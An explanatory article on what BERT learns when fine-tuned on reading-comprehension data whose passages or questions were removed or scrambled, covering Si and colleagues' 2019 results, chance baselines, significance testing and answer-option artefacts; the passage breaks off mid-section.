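# Training language models on un-answerable data: why models beat chance when passages or questions are removed or scrambled

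## Reading tests, chance, and the four pairings of corrupted and clean data

To train a language model on un-answerable data, researchers take a reading-comprehension dataset, delete or scramble text that a person would need to answer the questions, and train the model on what remains, with the original correct answers still attached. They then give the model the ordinary test, with nothing missing. *What does BERT Learn from Multiple-Choice Reading Comprehension Datasets?* (Si, Wang and colleagues, 2019) reports this experiment with BERT, a language model from Google, which scored above random guessing on every dataset tried. Perhaps a model can pass such tests without much reading. Perhaps BERT could already read well enough before this training, and the damaged data did little more than familiarise it with the test format. Both explanations could be true, and distinguishing between them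 requires attention to what each experiment measures.

### The test item and the model

A multiple-choice reading item consists of a passage, a question, a list of options and a label that records the correct option. *RACE* (Lai, Xie and colleagues, 2017) contains 97,687 such questions on 27,933 passages, collected from English exams for Chinese students aged 12 to 18. One passage is about Alice Brown, a girl in an English village when the receiver of a letter paid the postage. She looks at an envelope, then hands it back to the mailman and says she cannot afford it. A gentleman pays for her, and she explains that she had already got the news from signs her fiancé had drawn on the outside. The question asks why she handed the letter back, and the four options include "she had no money to pay the postage" and "she had already known what was written in the letter". The label marks the latter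 as correct, so a reader who stopped halfway through the story would probably get it wrong.

RACE has a middle-school part, RACE-M, and a harder high-school part, RACE-H. MCTest (Richardson, 2013) is an older and much smaller dataset in the same format, with multiple-choice questions about fictional stories.

Other reading tests use span extraction, in which the model gets no answer options and must mark the part of the passage that answers the question. *SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) is the best-known dataset of this kind, with more than 100,000 questions on Wikipedia articles. Researchers usually score answers by F1, which gives partial credit for word overlap between the predicted and correct spans.

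BERT learns in two stages, pre-training and fine-tuning (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018, *BERT*). In pre-training, the model processes about 3.3 billion words of books and Wikipedia. The procedure selects 15% of the word pieces, hides most of them, and trains the model to recover the originals from the surrounding text. The model also learns to judge whether one stretch of text followed another in the source. Neither task needs hand-written labels. Fine-tuning then continues training all the model's parameters on labelled examples of one task. The large version of BERT, which Si and colleagues used, has 340 million parameters, and a multiple-choice task adds one vector of 1,024 more.

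That vector does the scoring. For an item with four options, the program builds four sequences, each made of the passage, the question and one option, with a special classification marker at the front. The network processes each sequence separately and produces a vector $C_i$ at the marker's position. The dot product of $C_i$ with the new vector $w$ is the score of option $i$, and a softmax turns the four scores into probabilities:

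$$p_i = \frac{e^{w \cdot C_i}}{\sum_j e^{w \cdot C_j}}$$

Fine-tuning raises the probability of the labelled option, and at test time the option with the highest probability is the model's answer.

If researchers delete the passage, the program builds four shorter sequences, the network still produces four scores, and training proceeds as before. The network scores each option separately, without its letter or the other three options in the input. A cue can therefore help only if it appears in a single option or in how that option matches whatever passage and question the sequence contains.

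For span extraction, fine-tuning similarly adds a start vector and an end vector. The model scores each span's first word against the start vector and its last word against the end vector, then picks the span with the highest combined score.

### Two senses of "unanswerable"

In the 2019 experiment, an un-answerable item is a training item whose passage or question researchers have removed or scrambled while keeping the original correct answer as the label. For example, if they remove Alice's story, the question is still why a girl handed a letter back, and "she had already known what was written in the letter" is still marked correct. Nothing left in the item supports that answer over the others, and a person would probably choose the lack of money instead. Training still pushes the model towards the labelled option. A corrupted training set is one made of such items.

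Much of the literature uses "unanswerable" differently. Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018), in *Know What You Don't Know*, added 53,775 "unanswerable" questions to SQuAD to make SQuAD 2.0. Crowdworkers wrote them so that the paragraph contained something of the right type but no answer. For example, one paragraph mentions the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940 and a 1937 treaty on whale hunting that it doesn't name, and the question asks for the name of the treaty. The correct response is to abstain, so the label is "no answer". Devlin and colleagues let BERT abstain by pointing at the classification marker instead of at words in the passage, unless the best span in the passage outscores the marker by a set margin. Sen and Saffari (2020), in *What do Models Learn from Question Answering Datasets?*, call such questions "impossible" as well as unanswerable.

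The SQuAD 2.0 item is correctly labeled "no answer", and training on such items teaches a model to abstain. Alice's stripped item is instead labeled with a definite answer that the input cannot justify, and the model gets no credit for abstaining.

### Four ways to pair training and test data

Researchers can corrupt the training set, the test set, both or neither.

| | Clean test set | Corrupted test set |
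|---|---|---|
| Clean training set | Ordinary performance | Test-time ablation |
| Corrupted training set | Corrupted training, clean test | Partial-input baseline |

Ordinary performance is the number on a leaderboard. For the BERT model of Si and colleagues on RACE-M it was 75.6%.

Test-time ablation measures how much a normally trained model depends on the information removed from its input. Sen and Saffari fine-tuned BERT on intact SQuAD 2.0 and then shuffled the sentences in the test passages. F1 fell only from 75.6 to 70.5, so most of the model's success did not depend on sentence order. A large drop would have been harder to interpret, because the altered inputs differ from anything in the fine-tuning data, and a model may do worse because the inputs are unfamiliar as well as because information is lost.

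A partial-input baseline avoids that mismatch by corrupting the training and test data in the same way. In *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) reduce every training and test example to one chosen part of the input, then train a new model from scratch and test it, both on the reduced data. If the model does well, that part predicts the label by itself. Kaushik and Lipton (2018) applied the idea to several reading datasets in *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?* They paired passages with randomly assigned questions, or replaced passages with gibberish that contained the candidate answers at random places, because leaving blanks would have meant changing the models. On SQuAD, their question-only model scored an F1 of 4.0, compared with 79.1 for the same architecture on intact data. A high score would have counted against the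 dataset because it would prove that a cue exists, but models given the full input might not rely on that cue, as *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) notes.

Training on corrupted data and testing on clean data is often confused with the partial-input baseline, because the training is identical. In the partial-input baseline, the test set also lacks passages, so they cannot contribute to the score. But when a BERT model is fine-tuned on RACE-M without passages and tested on clean data, it receives the whole passage with every test question. Its correct answers may come from cues in the questions and options, which it could have learned from the corrupted data, or from the passage, through simple word matching or abilities left over from pretraining. The 48.1% that Si and colleagues report for this condition therefore does not measure the share of RACE-M questions that BERT can answer without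 the passage. That share could be lower, because the test passages may have helped, or higher, because long passages may have hurt the performance of a model tuned on short sequences. Determining it would require running the partial-input baseline.

Si and colleagues do not consistently distinguish their method from partial-input baselines. They state that they left the test set unmodified, but their survey of earlier work groups their method with Kaushik and Lipton's baselines under "partial data training". Their discussion also presents the scores as what BERT achieves "without even reading the question or the passage". That phrase describes a partial-input baseline, whereas their model lacked those texts in training but had them at test.

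### Chance and trivial baselines

These scores are usually compared with chance, which *Stronger Random Baselines for In-Context Learning* (Yauney and Mimno, 2024) defines as the expected accuracy of guessing uniformly at random. With $m$ options, chance is $1/m$, or 25% for four options, 33.3% for three, and 50% for two. It does not depend on how evenly the correct answers are spread over the letters. A single run of random guesses will score near this value but seldom exactly on it. Lai and colleagues list 24.6% as the random score on RACE-M, which looks like the result of one such run.

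Beating chance is a low bar, because some very crude rules beat it too, such as always giving the most frequent label in the training set. In *Evaluating the Feasibility of Inferring Dietary Behavior Change Receptivity from Egocentric Images* (2026), where the task was to predict people's answers on a five-point scale, random guessing averaged 20.5% and the most frequent label 34.0%. The proposed method reached 40.1%, nearly double the random score but only six points above a rule that ignores its input. This rule is a minor worry for multiple-choice reading with BERT. The sequences do not contain the option letters, so the model cannot favour, say, option C.

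Si and colleagues found that always picking the longest option gets 29.1% on RACE-M and 34.6% on MC160, the smaller part of MCTest. BERT can learn this rule from the options alone by giving longer options higher scores.

Neither rule uses the passage, so for a clean test it makes sense to add one that does. Lai and colleagues' sliding-window program joins the question to each option and picks the option whose words best match any window of the passage, giving rarer words more weight. It has no neural network, and they tuned only the window size. It scores 37.3% on RACE-M. Any model that has the passage at test time can therefore score about twelve points above chance by matching words, whatever its training data looked like.

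### The retained share

Chance differs between datasets, and so does the score after clean training, which makes raw accuracies awkward to compare. *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (2024) recommends metrics on which a guesser's score is known in advance. The retained share does this by placing chance at zero and clean training at one:

$$\text{retained share} = \frac{\text{accuracy after corrupted training} - \text{chance}}{\text{accuracy after clean training} - \text{chance}}$$

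On RACE-M, training without passages gave 48.1% accuracy and clean training gave 75.6%. The retained share of above-chance accuracy is (48.1 − 25) / (75.6 − 25) = 23.1 / 50.6, or about 46%. Dividing the raw accuracies would give 64%, which overstates the retained share because it includes the 25 points expected from random guessing.

The 46% figure uses chance as the floor. It drops to 41% if the floor is the longest-option rule, and to 28% if it is the sliding window. Because the figure is a ratio of averages, it does not imply that the model kept 46% of some skill, or that it correctly answered the same questions as the cleanly trained model. A model could reach 46% by methods that the cleanly trained model never uses. When clean training barely beats chance, the denominator is small, so a few questions can change the ratio a lot.

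### Testing a score against chance

On a small test a guesser can land several points above 25% by luck. The number of correct guesses on $n$ questions follows a binomial distribution, and the standard error of the accuracy (its typical deviation from the expected value) is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

where $p$ is the chance of a correct guess. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the same formula for right-or-wrong scores, with the observed accuracy in place of $p$.

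MC160 has 240 test questions with four options each, so the standard error of guessing is √(0.25 × 0.75 / 240), about 2.8 percentage points. The lowest score in the 2019 experiment was 31.8% on this test, after training with neither passage nor question. That is 6.8 points above chance, or about 2.4 standard errors. A score of 31.8% does not correspond to a whole number of questions, and Si and colleagues do not explain why; 76 correct answers would make 31.7%. By the exact binomial calculation, a guesser has a little over a 1% chance of getting 76 or more right, so luck is an unlikely but possible explanation.

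An interval around the score is more informative than a yes-or-no verdict. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, warn that the textbook interval, the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, is too narrow on tests of fewer than a few hundred questions. In their simulations with 100 questions, intervals meant to contain the true value 95% of the time did so 92.5% of the time. They recommend alternatives such as the Wilson interval, which for 76 correct out of 240 runs from about 26% to 38%. Chance falls just below this range. Always picking the longest option scores 34.6%, which is well inside the range and higher than the model's own score, so on MC160 this version of BERT does better than chance but not better than the longest-option rule.

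The calculation so far treats the 240 questions as independent, but MCTest attaches four questions to each story (*Joint Learning of Sentence Embeddings for Relevance and Entailment*, 2016), so they come from about 60 stories. This doesn't affect a pure guesser, which guesses afresh on each question. But a model whose true accuracy happens to be 25% may do well on all the questions about one story and badly on those about the next, which makes its average vary more than the simple formula allows. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) uses the standard correction from survey sampling, which multiplies the variance by $1 + (m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is here the number of questions per source and $\rho$ is the correlation between results on questions that share a source. With four questions per story and a correlation of 0.1, the standard error grows from 2.8 to 3.2 points, and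 31.8% is 2.1 standard errors above chance. A correlation of that size is plausible, because Miller found that grouping by passage made the standard error on RACE-H 1.10 times as large. On DROP, which has many more questions per passage, the factor was 3.05.

Repeated attempts weaken the evidence further. Yauney and Mimno point out that anyone who reports the best of several runs should compare it with the best of the same number of random guessers. On a 240-question test, the best of ten guessers would score about 29% on average, and at least one of the ten would get 76 or more questions right about 11% of the time.

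These refinements matter for MC160 because it is small. RACE-M has 1,436 test questions, so the standard error of guessing is only 1.1 points, and the 48.1% accuracy after training without passages is about twenty standard errors above chance.

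## The 2019 experiment: BERT trained on un-answerable items

Chenglei Si, Shuohang Wang, Min-Yen Kan and Jing Jiang published the experiment in October 2019. BERT was then the usual baseline for reading tests, and they wanted to know what it learned from fine-tuning on them. In one half of the paper, they trained BERT normally and then added unreadable sentences to the test items. In the other half, they corrupted the training items and left the test items unchanged.

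### The datasets

They used five datasets, two of which come in two parts, so there are seven training sets and seven tests.

| Dataset | Options | Training questions | Development questions | Test questions | Average words in passage / question / answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MC160 | 4 | 280 | 120 | 240 | 204 / 8 / 3 |
| MC500 | 4 | 1,200 | 200 | 600 | 212 / 8 / 3 |
| RACE-M | 4 | 25,421 | 1,436 | 1,436 | 231 / 9 / 4 |
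| RACE-H | 4 | 62,445 | 3,451 | 3,498 | 353 / 10 / 6 |
| MCScript | 2 | 9,731 | 1,411 | 2,797 | 196 / 8 / 4 |
| MCScript2.0 | 2 | 14,191 | 2,020 | 3,610 | 164 / 8 / 3 |
| DREAM | 3 | 6,116 | 2,040 | 2,041 | 86 / 9 / 5 |

MC160 and MC500 are the two parts of MCTest. Richardson paid crowdworkers to each write a short story for young children and four multiple-choice questions about it. In one story, James the Turtle pulls all the pudding off the shelves of a grocery store. The workers had to use words from the story in the wrong options, so that a program couldn't find the answer by picking the only option that appeared in the text.

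For *MCScript*, Ostermann, Modi and colleagues (2018) collected stories about everyday activities such as taking a shower or planting a tree. Some crowdworkers wrote questions knowing only the activity, and others then read a story and wrote right and wrong answers. For each question, the researchers kept the right answer that shared the fewest words with the story. Picking the option that shares the most words with the story therefore scores only 54.4%, against 50% for chance.

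Questions written without a story tend to have standard answers. Ostermann, Roth and Pinkal (2019), in *MCScript2.0*, give the example "Where did they wash their hair?", whose answer is almost always "in the shower". For their new dataset, they had workers write questions about particular sentences, then hid those sentences from the workers who wrote the answers. For the wrong option, they chose the candidate that was hardest for a simple classifier to tell from the right answer.

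The DREAM dataset consists of dialogues from exams for Chinese learners of English. In *DREAM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2019) estimate that about 85% of the dataset's questions require information from more than one sentence.

Two details of the setup affect the MCScript2.0 scores. The test set was not yet public, so Si and colleagues tested on the 2,020 development questions. They also trained on the MCScript and MCScript2.0 training sets together, 23,922 questions in all. Because MCScript2.0 reuses the MCScript stories, BERT may have seen some of the stories it was tested on during training, with different questions.

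### Six corruptions of the training set

Si and colleagues corrupted each training set in six ways. They shuffled the words of the passage, the question, or both, or they removed one or both. The answer options and labels stayed the same. They then fine-tuned BERT-large on each corrupted training set and tested it on the intact test set.

The paper prints one shuffled item, from DREAM. The dialogue begins "making not class. definitely If stick any dancing worth time" and continues this way for about twenty more words. The intact question asks what the man suggests the woman do. The options are "Consult her dancing teacher", "Take a more interesting class" and "Continue her dancing class", and the last is labeled correct. If the dialogue had been removed instead, BERT would have trained on the question with each option, or on the options alone if the question had been removed too.

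Si and colleagues say that people can only guess the answers to such items. They did not test this on people, and I expect it is false for this item. The dialogue has fewer than thirty words, and a patient reader can put most of them back in order and learn that the woman is considering dropping her dancing class because she is making no progress, and that the man would stick with it.

Word counting also works, since "Continue her dancing class" is the only option that contains both "dancing" and "class". Items with only the question removed are often answerable too. Here, the intact dialogue shows that the man is against dropping the class, and only one option matches his view. The term "un-answerable" is most accurate when the passage is missing, or when it is long and scrambled, as in RACE-H.

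### The scores

The table gives accuracy on the intact tests, in percent. The word-matching row comes from the teams that built the datasets, and MCScript2.0 has no comparable figure.

| Training data or baseline | MC160 | MC500 | RACE-M | RACE-H | MCScript | MCScript2.0 | DREAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 50 | 50 | 33.3 |
| Longest option | 34.6 | 35.0 | 29.1 | 29.2 | 55.0 | 58.7 | 34.3 |
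| Word matching | 66.3 | 56.7 | 37.3 | 30.4 | 54.4 | – | 44.6 |
| Passage shuffled | 60.2 | 50.8 | 63.2 | 56.6 | 86.5 | 81.6 | 46.8 |
| Question shuffled | 70.8 | 62.9 | 72.7 | 62.5 | 86.7 | 83.6 | 50.5 |
| Both shuffled | 60.8 | 49.2 | 60.6 | 55.0 | 83.3 | 77.0 | 41.2 |
| Passage removed | 38.7 | 38.7 | 48.1 | 51.5 | 76.8 | 73.6 | 41.9 |
| Question removed | 61.7 | 59.5 | 57.7 | 57.8 | 84.5 | 80.2 | 62.2 |
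| Both removed | 31.8 | 38.3 | 41.9 | 45.3 | 72.5 | 68.1 | 41.5 |
| Clean training | 74.7 | 69.3 | 75.6 | 64.7 | 87.7 | 83.9 | 62.8 |

All 42 scores after corrupted training are above chance. The retained share puts them on a common scale. For RACE-H without passages it is (51.5 − 25) / (64.7 − 25), or 67%. For MCScript without passages it is (76.8 − 50) / (87.7 − 50), or 71%, and for DREAM without questions (62.2 − 33.3) / (62.8 − 33.3), or 98%. The full set, in percent:

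| Training data | MC160 | MC500 | RACE-M | RACE-H | MCScript | MCScript2.0 | DREAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passage shuffled | 71 | 58 | 75 | 80 | 97 | 93 | 46 |
| Question shuffled | 92 | 86 | 94 | 94 | 97 | 99 | 58 |
| Both shuffled | 72 | 55 | 70 | 76 | 88 | 80 | 27 |
| Passage removed | 28 | 31 | 46 | 67 | 71 | 70 | 29 |
| Question removed | 74 | 78 | 65 | 83 | 92 | 89 | 98 |
| Both removed | 14 | 30 | 33 | 51 | 60 | 53 | 28 |

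Removing the passage lowers accuracy more than removing the question on every dataset, as expected for a reading test, but the size of the loss varies a great deal. When trained without passages, BERT keeps less than a third of its above-chance accuracy on MCTest and DREAM, and about 70% on both versions of MCScript. The filtering of wrong options in MCScript2.0 made little difference to BERT, whose score without passages fell only from 76.8% on MCScript to 73.6% on MCScript2.0. It was very effective against the kind of classifier that did the filtering, which scored 79% on MCScript and 61% on MCScript2.0 in tests by Ostermann, Roth and Pinkal. The larger combined training set may have helped BERT.

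These shares depend on the clean-training scores, and other teams got different scores from BERT-large. Ran, Li and colleagues (2019) list 76.4% on RACE-M in *Option Comparison Network for Multiple-choice Reading Comprehension*, close to the 75.6% above, but their 68.8% on RACE-H is four points higher than the score above. *Dual Co-Matching Network for Multi-choice Reading Comprehension* (2019) lists 76.6% and 70.1%. Using either RACE-H score instead would lower the share retained without passages from 67% to about 60%. On DREAM, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2019) got 66.9% in *MMM*, which would lower the share retained without questions from 98% to 86%.

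The results differ more on MCTest. Jin and colleagues got 65.0% on MC160 and 75.2% on MC500, while the table gives 74.7% and 69.3%, so BERT did better on MC500 in their tests but on MC160 in the table. With their MC160 figure as the baseline, BERT's retained share after training on shuffled questions would be about 115%, so the MCTest shares are rough at best.

### Three conclusions and the evidence for them

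Si and colleagues drew three conclusions from the two halves of their paper:

- Fine-tuned BERT has mainly learned which keywords lead to the right answer, and has not learned to understand or reason.
- BERT does not need correct syntax to solve the task.
- The datasets contain artefacts that make them solvable without the full context.

The keyword claim rests heavily on the experiments with unreadable sentences, but the training experiment supports part of it. On all seven tests, BERT did better after training on shuffled passages than after training with no passages. The gain was 21.5 points on MC160 and 4.9 on DREAM. Shuffled words were therefore useful for training, most likely because they included keywords. BERT may still have learned much more than keywords from passages in the right order, since training on those beat training on shuffled passages by 8 to 19 points on five of the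 seven tests. The difference was only 1.2 points on MCScript and 2.3 on MCScript2.0.

The same differences count against the claim that BERT is "insensitive to the word order". The experiment also cannot show whether BERT needs syntax to answer the test questions. The training passages were scrambled, but the test passages were in perfect English, and BERT had been pretrained on billions of words of ordinary English. A good score shows only that BERT can do without correct syntax in its fine-tuning data.

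The paper's main examples of artefacts are BERT's scores after training without passages, 76.8% on MCScript and 73.6% on MCScript2.0. Si and colleagues call these close to the scores from full training, and the raw accuracies are within eleven points. But guessing alone would get half the questions right, and BERT lost about 30% of its gain over guessing. The evidence for artefacts is still stronger here than on most of the other datasets. Word matching barely beats chance on MCScript, so simple overlap with the test passages is unlikely to account for the 76.8%.

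Richardson combined the sliding window with a penalty for options whose words appear far from the question's words in the passage. The resulting program scores 66.3% on MC160, higher than BERT after training on five of the six corruptions, and 56.7% on MC500, higher than BERT after four. Sun and colleagues ran the same program on DREAM, where it scores 44.6%, higher than BERT after three. In these twelve cases, BERT had the whole passage at test time and still did worse than a program that counts words. BERT's scores in these cases are above chance, but they are weak evidence that the options or questions give the answer away.

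### Results that do not fit

Si and colleagues write that BERT was much better than both guessing and the longest-option rule in all the settings. Its 31.8% on MC160 contradicts this, as it is about seven questions below the rule's score. On MC500 with both texts removed, BERT scored 38.3% against the rule's 35.0%, a difference of twenty questions out of 600, which is too small to call "much better". BERT may have had too little to learn from, with only 280 or 1,200 training items and options of about three words.

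On six datasets, BERT scores 2 to 15 points higher after training with shuffled questions ("Q-Shuffle") than after training with none ("Q-Remove"), and the paper concludes that shuffled questions are more useful in training. DREAM is an exception, where BERT scores 62.2% after training without questions and 50.5% after training with shuffled ones. With 2,041 test questions, the standard error of such a difference is about 1.5 points, so the choice of test questions can't explain the 11.7-point gap. It is also unclear why nine scrambled words should do more harm than removing them, which lowers the score by just 0.6 points. When both the passage and the question are corrupted, shuffling again does slightly worse than removal on DREAM, 41.2% against 41.5%.

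Training on scrambled questions may have led BERT to rely less on both the question and the dialogue, but the same should then have happened on RACE-M, where shuffled questions lowered the score by only 2.9 points. A bad training run or an error in the table seems at least as likely. Si and colleagues do not comment on the result.

Another puzzle is that BERT trained without passages does better on RACE-H than on RACE-M, although RACE-H is harder by every ordinary measure. Lai and colleagues found that crowdworkers scored 69.4% on RACE-H and 85.1% on RACE-M, and that word matching alone was enough for 11.3% of RACE-H questions and 29.4% of RACE-M questions. BERT trained on clean data also scores eleven points lower on RACE-H. But when trained without passages, it scores 51.5% on RACE-H and 48.1% on RACE-M, and RACE-H keeps the same 3.4-point lead when questions are removed as well. Each gap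 is a little over two standard errors, so test-set luck is a possible but unlikely explanation.

The two parts differ in ways that could produce this. RACE-H has two and a half times as many training questions, and its options average 5.8 words against 3.9, which leaves more room for a cue to the answer. Always choosing the longest option scores about 29% on both parts, so length alone is not the cue. Training on only 25,421 RACE-H items, to match the smaller part, would have shown whether the amount of data was responsible. If accuracy on RACE-H were still higher, the options or questions of the high-school exams would be the more likely source. Either way, a test that is harder for readers is not necessarily harder for a model that has learned to answer without the passage.

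### Missing controls

Repeated runs would easily have cleared up some of these puzzles. Fine-tuning BERT twice on the same data gives two different models. *Revisiting Few-sample BERT Fine-tuning* (2020) names three sources of this randomness: the starting values of the new weights, the order of the training items, and dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* (2020) reports many runs that differed only in these random choices. Their scores varied considerably, especially on small datasets, and the best run scored well above what one could expect from a single run.

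Si and colleagues report one number per table cell, without the spread or the number of runs. The 31.8%, 74.7% and 60.2% on MC160 don't correspond to whole numbers of correct answers, so they might be averages over several runs. The ten-point disagreement with Jin and colleagues on MC160 suggests how much two trainings of BERT-large can differ, although the settings may also have differed. Five runs per cell would have separated the effect of a corruption from the luck of one run and shown whether the 50.5% on DREAM was a fluke. The small differences on MC160, such as the one between 60.2% for shuffled passages and 60.8% when the questions are shuffled too, probably mean nothing.

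A corrupted test set would have provided the partial-input baseline, which separates the effect of cues in the questions and options from the effect of the test passages. The model scored 51.5% on RACE-H with passages in the test. If it had scored 51% without them, the passages would have contributed almost nothing, and RACE-H would have a serious problem with cues. A drop to 35% would instead suggest that the passages had helped.

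The same control would help with DREAM. After training without questions, BERT scored 62.2% on a test that had them. If it scored the same with the test questions removed too, the dialogue and the options would be enough for BERT's usual performance, and DREAM would hardly be testing whether a model can use a question. If the score fell, BERT must have been using the test questions even though it saw none in fine-tuning. To check the claim about syntax, it would be useful to give a scrambled test to both the model trained on clean data and the model trained on scrambled data.

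The hardest control to design is a measure of what BERT could do before this training. Without fine-tuning, BERT would score near chance however much English it had learned, because the vector that scores the options starts from random values. One could instead fine-tune it on a few dozen intact items. If that were enough to reach 48% on RACE-M, BERT would need only a little practice with the format, and it would be no surprise that training on 25,421 items without passages produces the same accuracy.

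Another test is to repeat the corrupted training on a network of the same design with random starting weights. Any accuracy above chance would then come from the corrupted items rather than from pretraining. Sun and colleagues made this comparison with intact DREAM items and a model based on an early GPT model. Accuracy on the development set was 57.6% with pretraining and 36.2% without it, barely above the 33.3% expected from guessing. Since the 6,116 intact items taught the network almost nothing without pretraining, the same items with their dialogues removed probably didn't teach BERT much about reading.

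A comparison with older models suggests that pretraining also mattered on RACE. The best neural model that Lai and colleagues trained on intact RACE data scored 44.2% on RACE-H, while BERT scored 45.3% after training on only the options. Pretraining may have made BERT better at finding cues in the options, or it may have given BERT reading skills that it used on the test passages. Training a network from random weights could not distinguish these explanations, because the network would lack both advantages. The test without passages could, because BERT would still be able to use cues in the options but would have no passage to read.

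## Training on the answer options alone

Removing the passage and question from a multiple-choice item leaves only the answer options and a label marking the correct one. A model can still learn from such items if correct and wrong options differ in some regular way across the dataset. They often do, because the correct option has to be true, while the wrong ones, called distractors, only have to be false and plausible. A regularity left by the writing process is called a dataset artefact, and a rule that uses it to pick answers is called a shortcut.

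### From a cue to a score

Take an invented item about a boat that turns back to harbour. Without its passage and question, only the options remain:

- The engine failed.
- The captain felt ill.
- The boat was probably low on fuel.
- The crew refused to sail.

Suppose the writers of this dataset were careful not to overstate the correct answers, so 30% of correct options contain a hedge such as "probably", compared with 10% of wrong ones. Suppose also that hedges occur independently and that there is no other cue.

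Fine-tuning raises the score of the labelled option relative to the other three. Hedged options carry the label more often than unhedged ones, so the network learns to score them higher, until its probabilities match the frequencies in the training data. When exactly one option has a hedge, the probability that it is the correct one is

$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.9^3}{0.3 \times 0.9^3 + 3 \times 0.7 \times 0.1 \times 0.9^2} \approx 0.56$$

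The softmax produces this probability when the hedged option scores about 1.35 higher than each of the others.

At test time the model picks the hedged option. About 39% of items have exactly one, and the model gets 56% of those right. Another 51% have no hedged option, so the model guesses and gets 25% right. The remaining 10% have two or more, and the model chooses among them and gets about 39% right. Overall accuracy is about 39%, fourteen points above chance, even though 70% of the correct options lack the cue.

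The clean test restores the passage and question but leaves the options unchanged. The same people wrote the training and test options, so "probably" still tends to appear in correct answers, and the model still gives options containing it a higher score. The cue could have less effect than in training, because the passage also affects each option's score. It would not help at all on a test whose writers don't tend to put "probably" in correct answers.

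### Cues in the options

Length is the easiest cue to check. Always choosing the longest option beats chance only slightly on RACE, and it does no better on a set of 11,990 four-option questions from a Ukrainian exam for judges. Ovcharov (2026) reports in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* that this rule gets 27.8% of the exam questions right, and that choosing the option with the most words gets 30.1%. The correct options are on average only 2.6 characters longer than the incorrect ones.

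The difference can be much larger in single items. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) includes a biology question about which cell components bacteria lack. The correct option lists six components, and the nine others list three each. Some models favour long options without any training on the dataset. *Investigating Length Bias and Robustness in LVLMs for Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2026) traces this preference inside a vision-language model, using 200 items whose correct option was the shorter one. The preference for the long wrong option appeared in the middle layers, well before the model settled on an answer.

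Wording can be a stronger clue to the correct answer than length. TruthfulQA is a benchmark of questions about common misconceptions, for which the true answer is often "no". In its two-option version, 25% of true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of false ones, according to *Judging by the Cover* (2026). That study fitted a logistic regression to six features of each answer: whether it opens with a negation, its number of negations, amount of hedging, word count, average token length and variety of vocabulary. Without the questions, this classifier correctly labelled 68.9% of the answers as true or false, compared with 50% for guessing.

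Another cue is how often people write about each option. If the options are Paris, Tallinn and Antananarivo, people write about Paris far more than the other two. Zotos, van Rijn and Nissim (2026), in *Corpus Prevalence of Multiple-Choice Question Options*, retrieved Wikipedia passages related to each set of options and assigned each passage to the option it most resembled. Always picking the option with the most passages scored up to 9 points above chance. Two of their three question sets were private university exams, so the result was not simply due to answers leaking onto the web.

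A model that scores each option separately, as BERT did in 2019, can use all these cues. Large language models usually get all the options in one prompt, so they can also compare them. In one chemistry question printed by Chandak and colleagues, nine of the ten numerical options end in "J/K", and the tenth, which is correct, is "0" with no unit.

The original multiple-choice TruthfulQA had a similar weakness. *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA* explains that many of the benchmark's reference answers were paraphrases of one another, written for grading free-form responses. When the paraphrases became wrong options, a model could beat chance by avoiding options that meant the same thing, since only one option could be correct.

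Overlap between options can also help identify the answer. One question in the judges' exam asks which acts a child under 14 may perform independently. Two of the four options are "perform minor everyday transactions", which is correct, and "perform various everyday transactions". If examiners often make a distractor by changing one word of the correct option, a candidate who notices the pair can discard the other two options and have an even chance of guessing correctly.

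Correct and incorrect options may have different authors. In HellaSwag, a test of commonsense reasoning, people wrote the correct answers and a language model generated the distractors. In *Artifacts or Abduction*, Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) gave four language models only the options, with a few solved examples in the prompt. The models outperformed always choosing the most frequent answer letter in 11 of 12 combinations of model and benchmark. The largest LLaMA-2 model got the highest score, 58.5%, on HellaSwag. On the two exam-based benchmarks, the models did worse when they had to judge each option separately, so some of their success there came from comparing options.

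### Hypothesis-only baselines

Researchers first studied such cues systematically in natural language inference. In this task, a model gets two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and must decide whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. To create SNLI, the best-known dataset for the task, crowdworkers read an image caption and wrote one hypothesis of each kind for it.

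Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. It scored 67.0% on SNLI, where always giving the most frequent label scores 34.3%. On the two test sets of MultiNLI, which draws on more varied texts, it scored 53.9% and 52.3%, where the same baseline scores about 35%.

The cues came from the workers' habits. Workers often contradicted a caption by adding "no" or "nobody", or by writing that someone was sleeping. They wrote entailed hypotheses by replacing specific words with general ones, such as "dog" with "animal". They added a purpose or a cause to many hypotheses that the caption left open, which made those hypotheses longer. The instructions may have encouraged some of this, because their example paired two dogs running through a field with "There are animals outdoors",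 and "animal" and "outdoors" were among the words most typical of entailment.

Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran the same kind of test on ten datasets with a neural network. It beat always guessing the most frequent label on six of them and scored 69.0% on SNLI. On one dataset it reached 86.6%, compared with 80.6% for the best published system, which used both sentences. On the other four it gave every item the same label, so the method does not find artefacts everywhere. The models in both studies saw only the hypotheses, so their scores can only have come from those.

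Hypotheses written by language models also contain clues to their labels. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports that classifiers trained on hypotheses from one language model did much better on hypotheses from other language models than on SNLI. The models probably write more like each other than like the crowdworkers who wrote SNLI's hypotheses.

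### Classifiers trained on options alone

Chandak and colleagues applied the method to benchmarks in current use. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a four-billion-parameter language model, to pick the correct answer from the options without the question. If a benchmark had a training set, they used it. Otherwise they split the test set at random, trained on one half and tested on the other. They also withheld the questions at test time, so the model's score directly measures its options-only accuracy.

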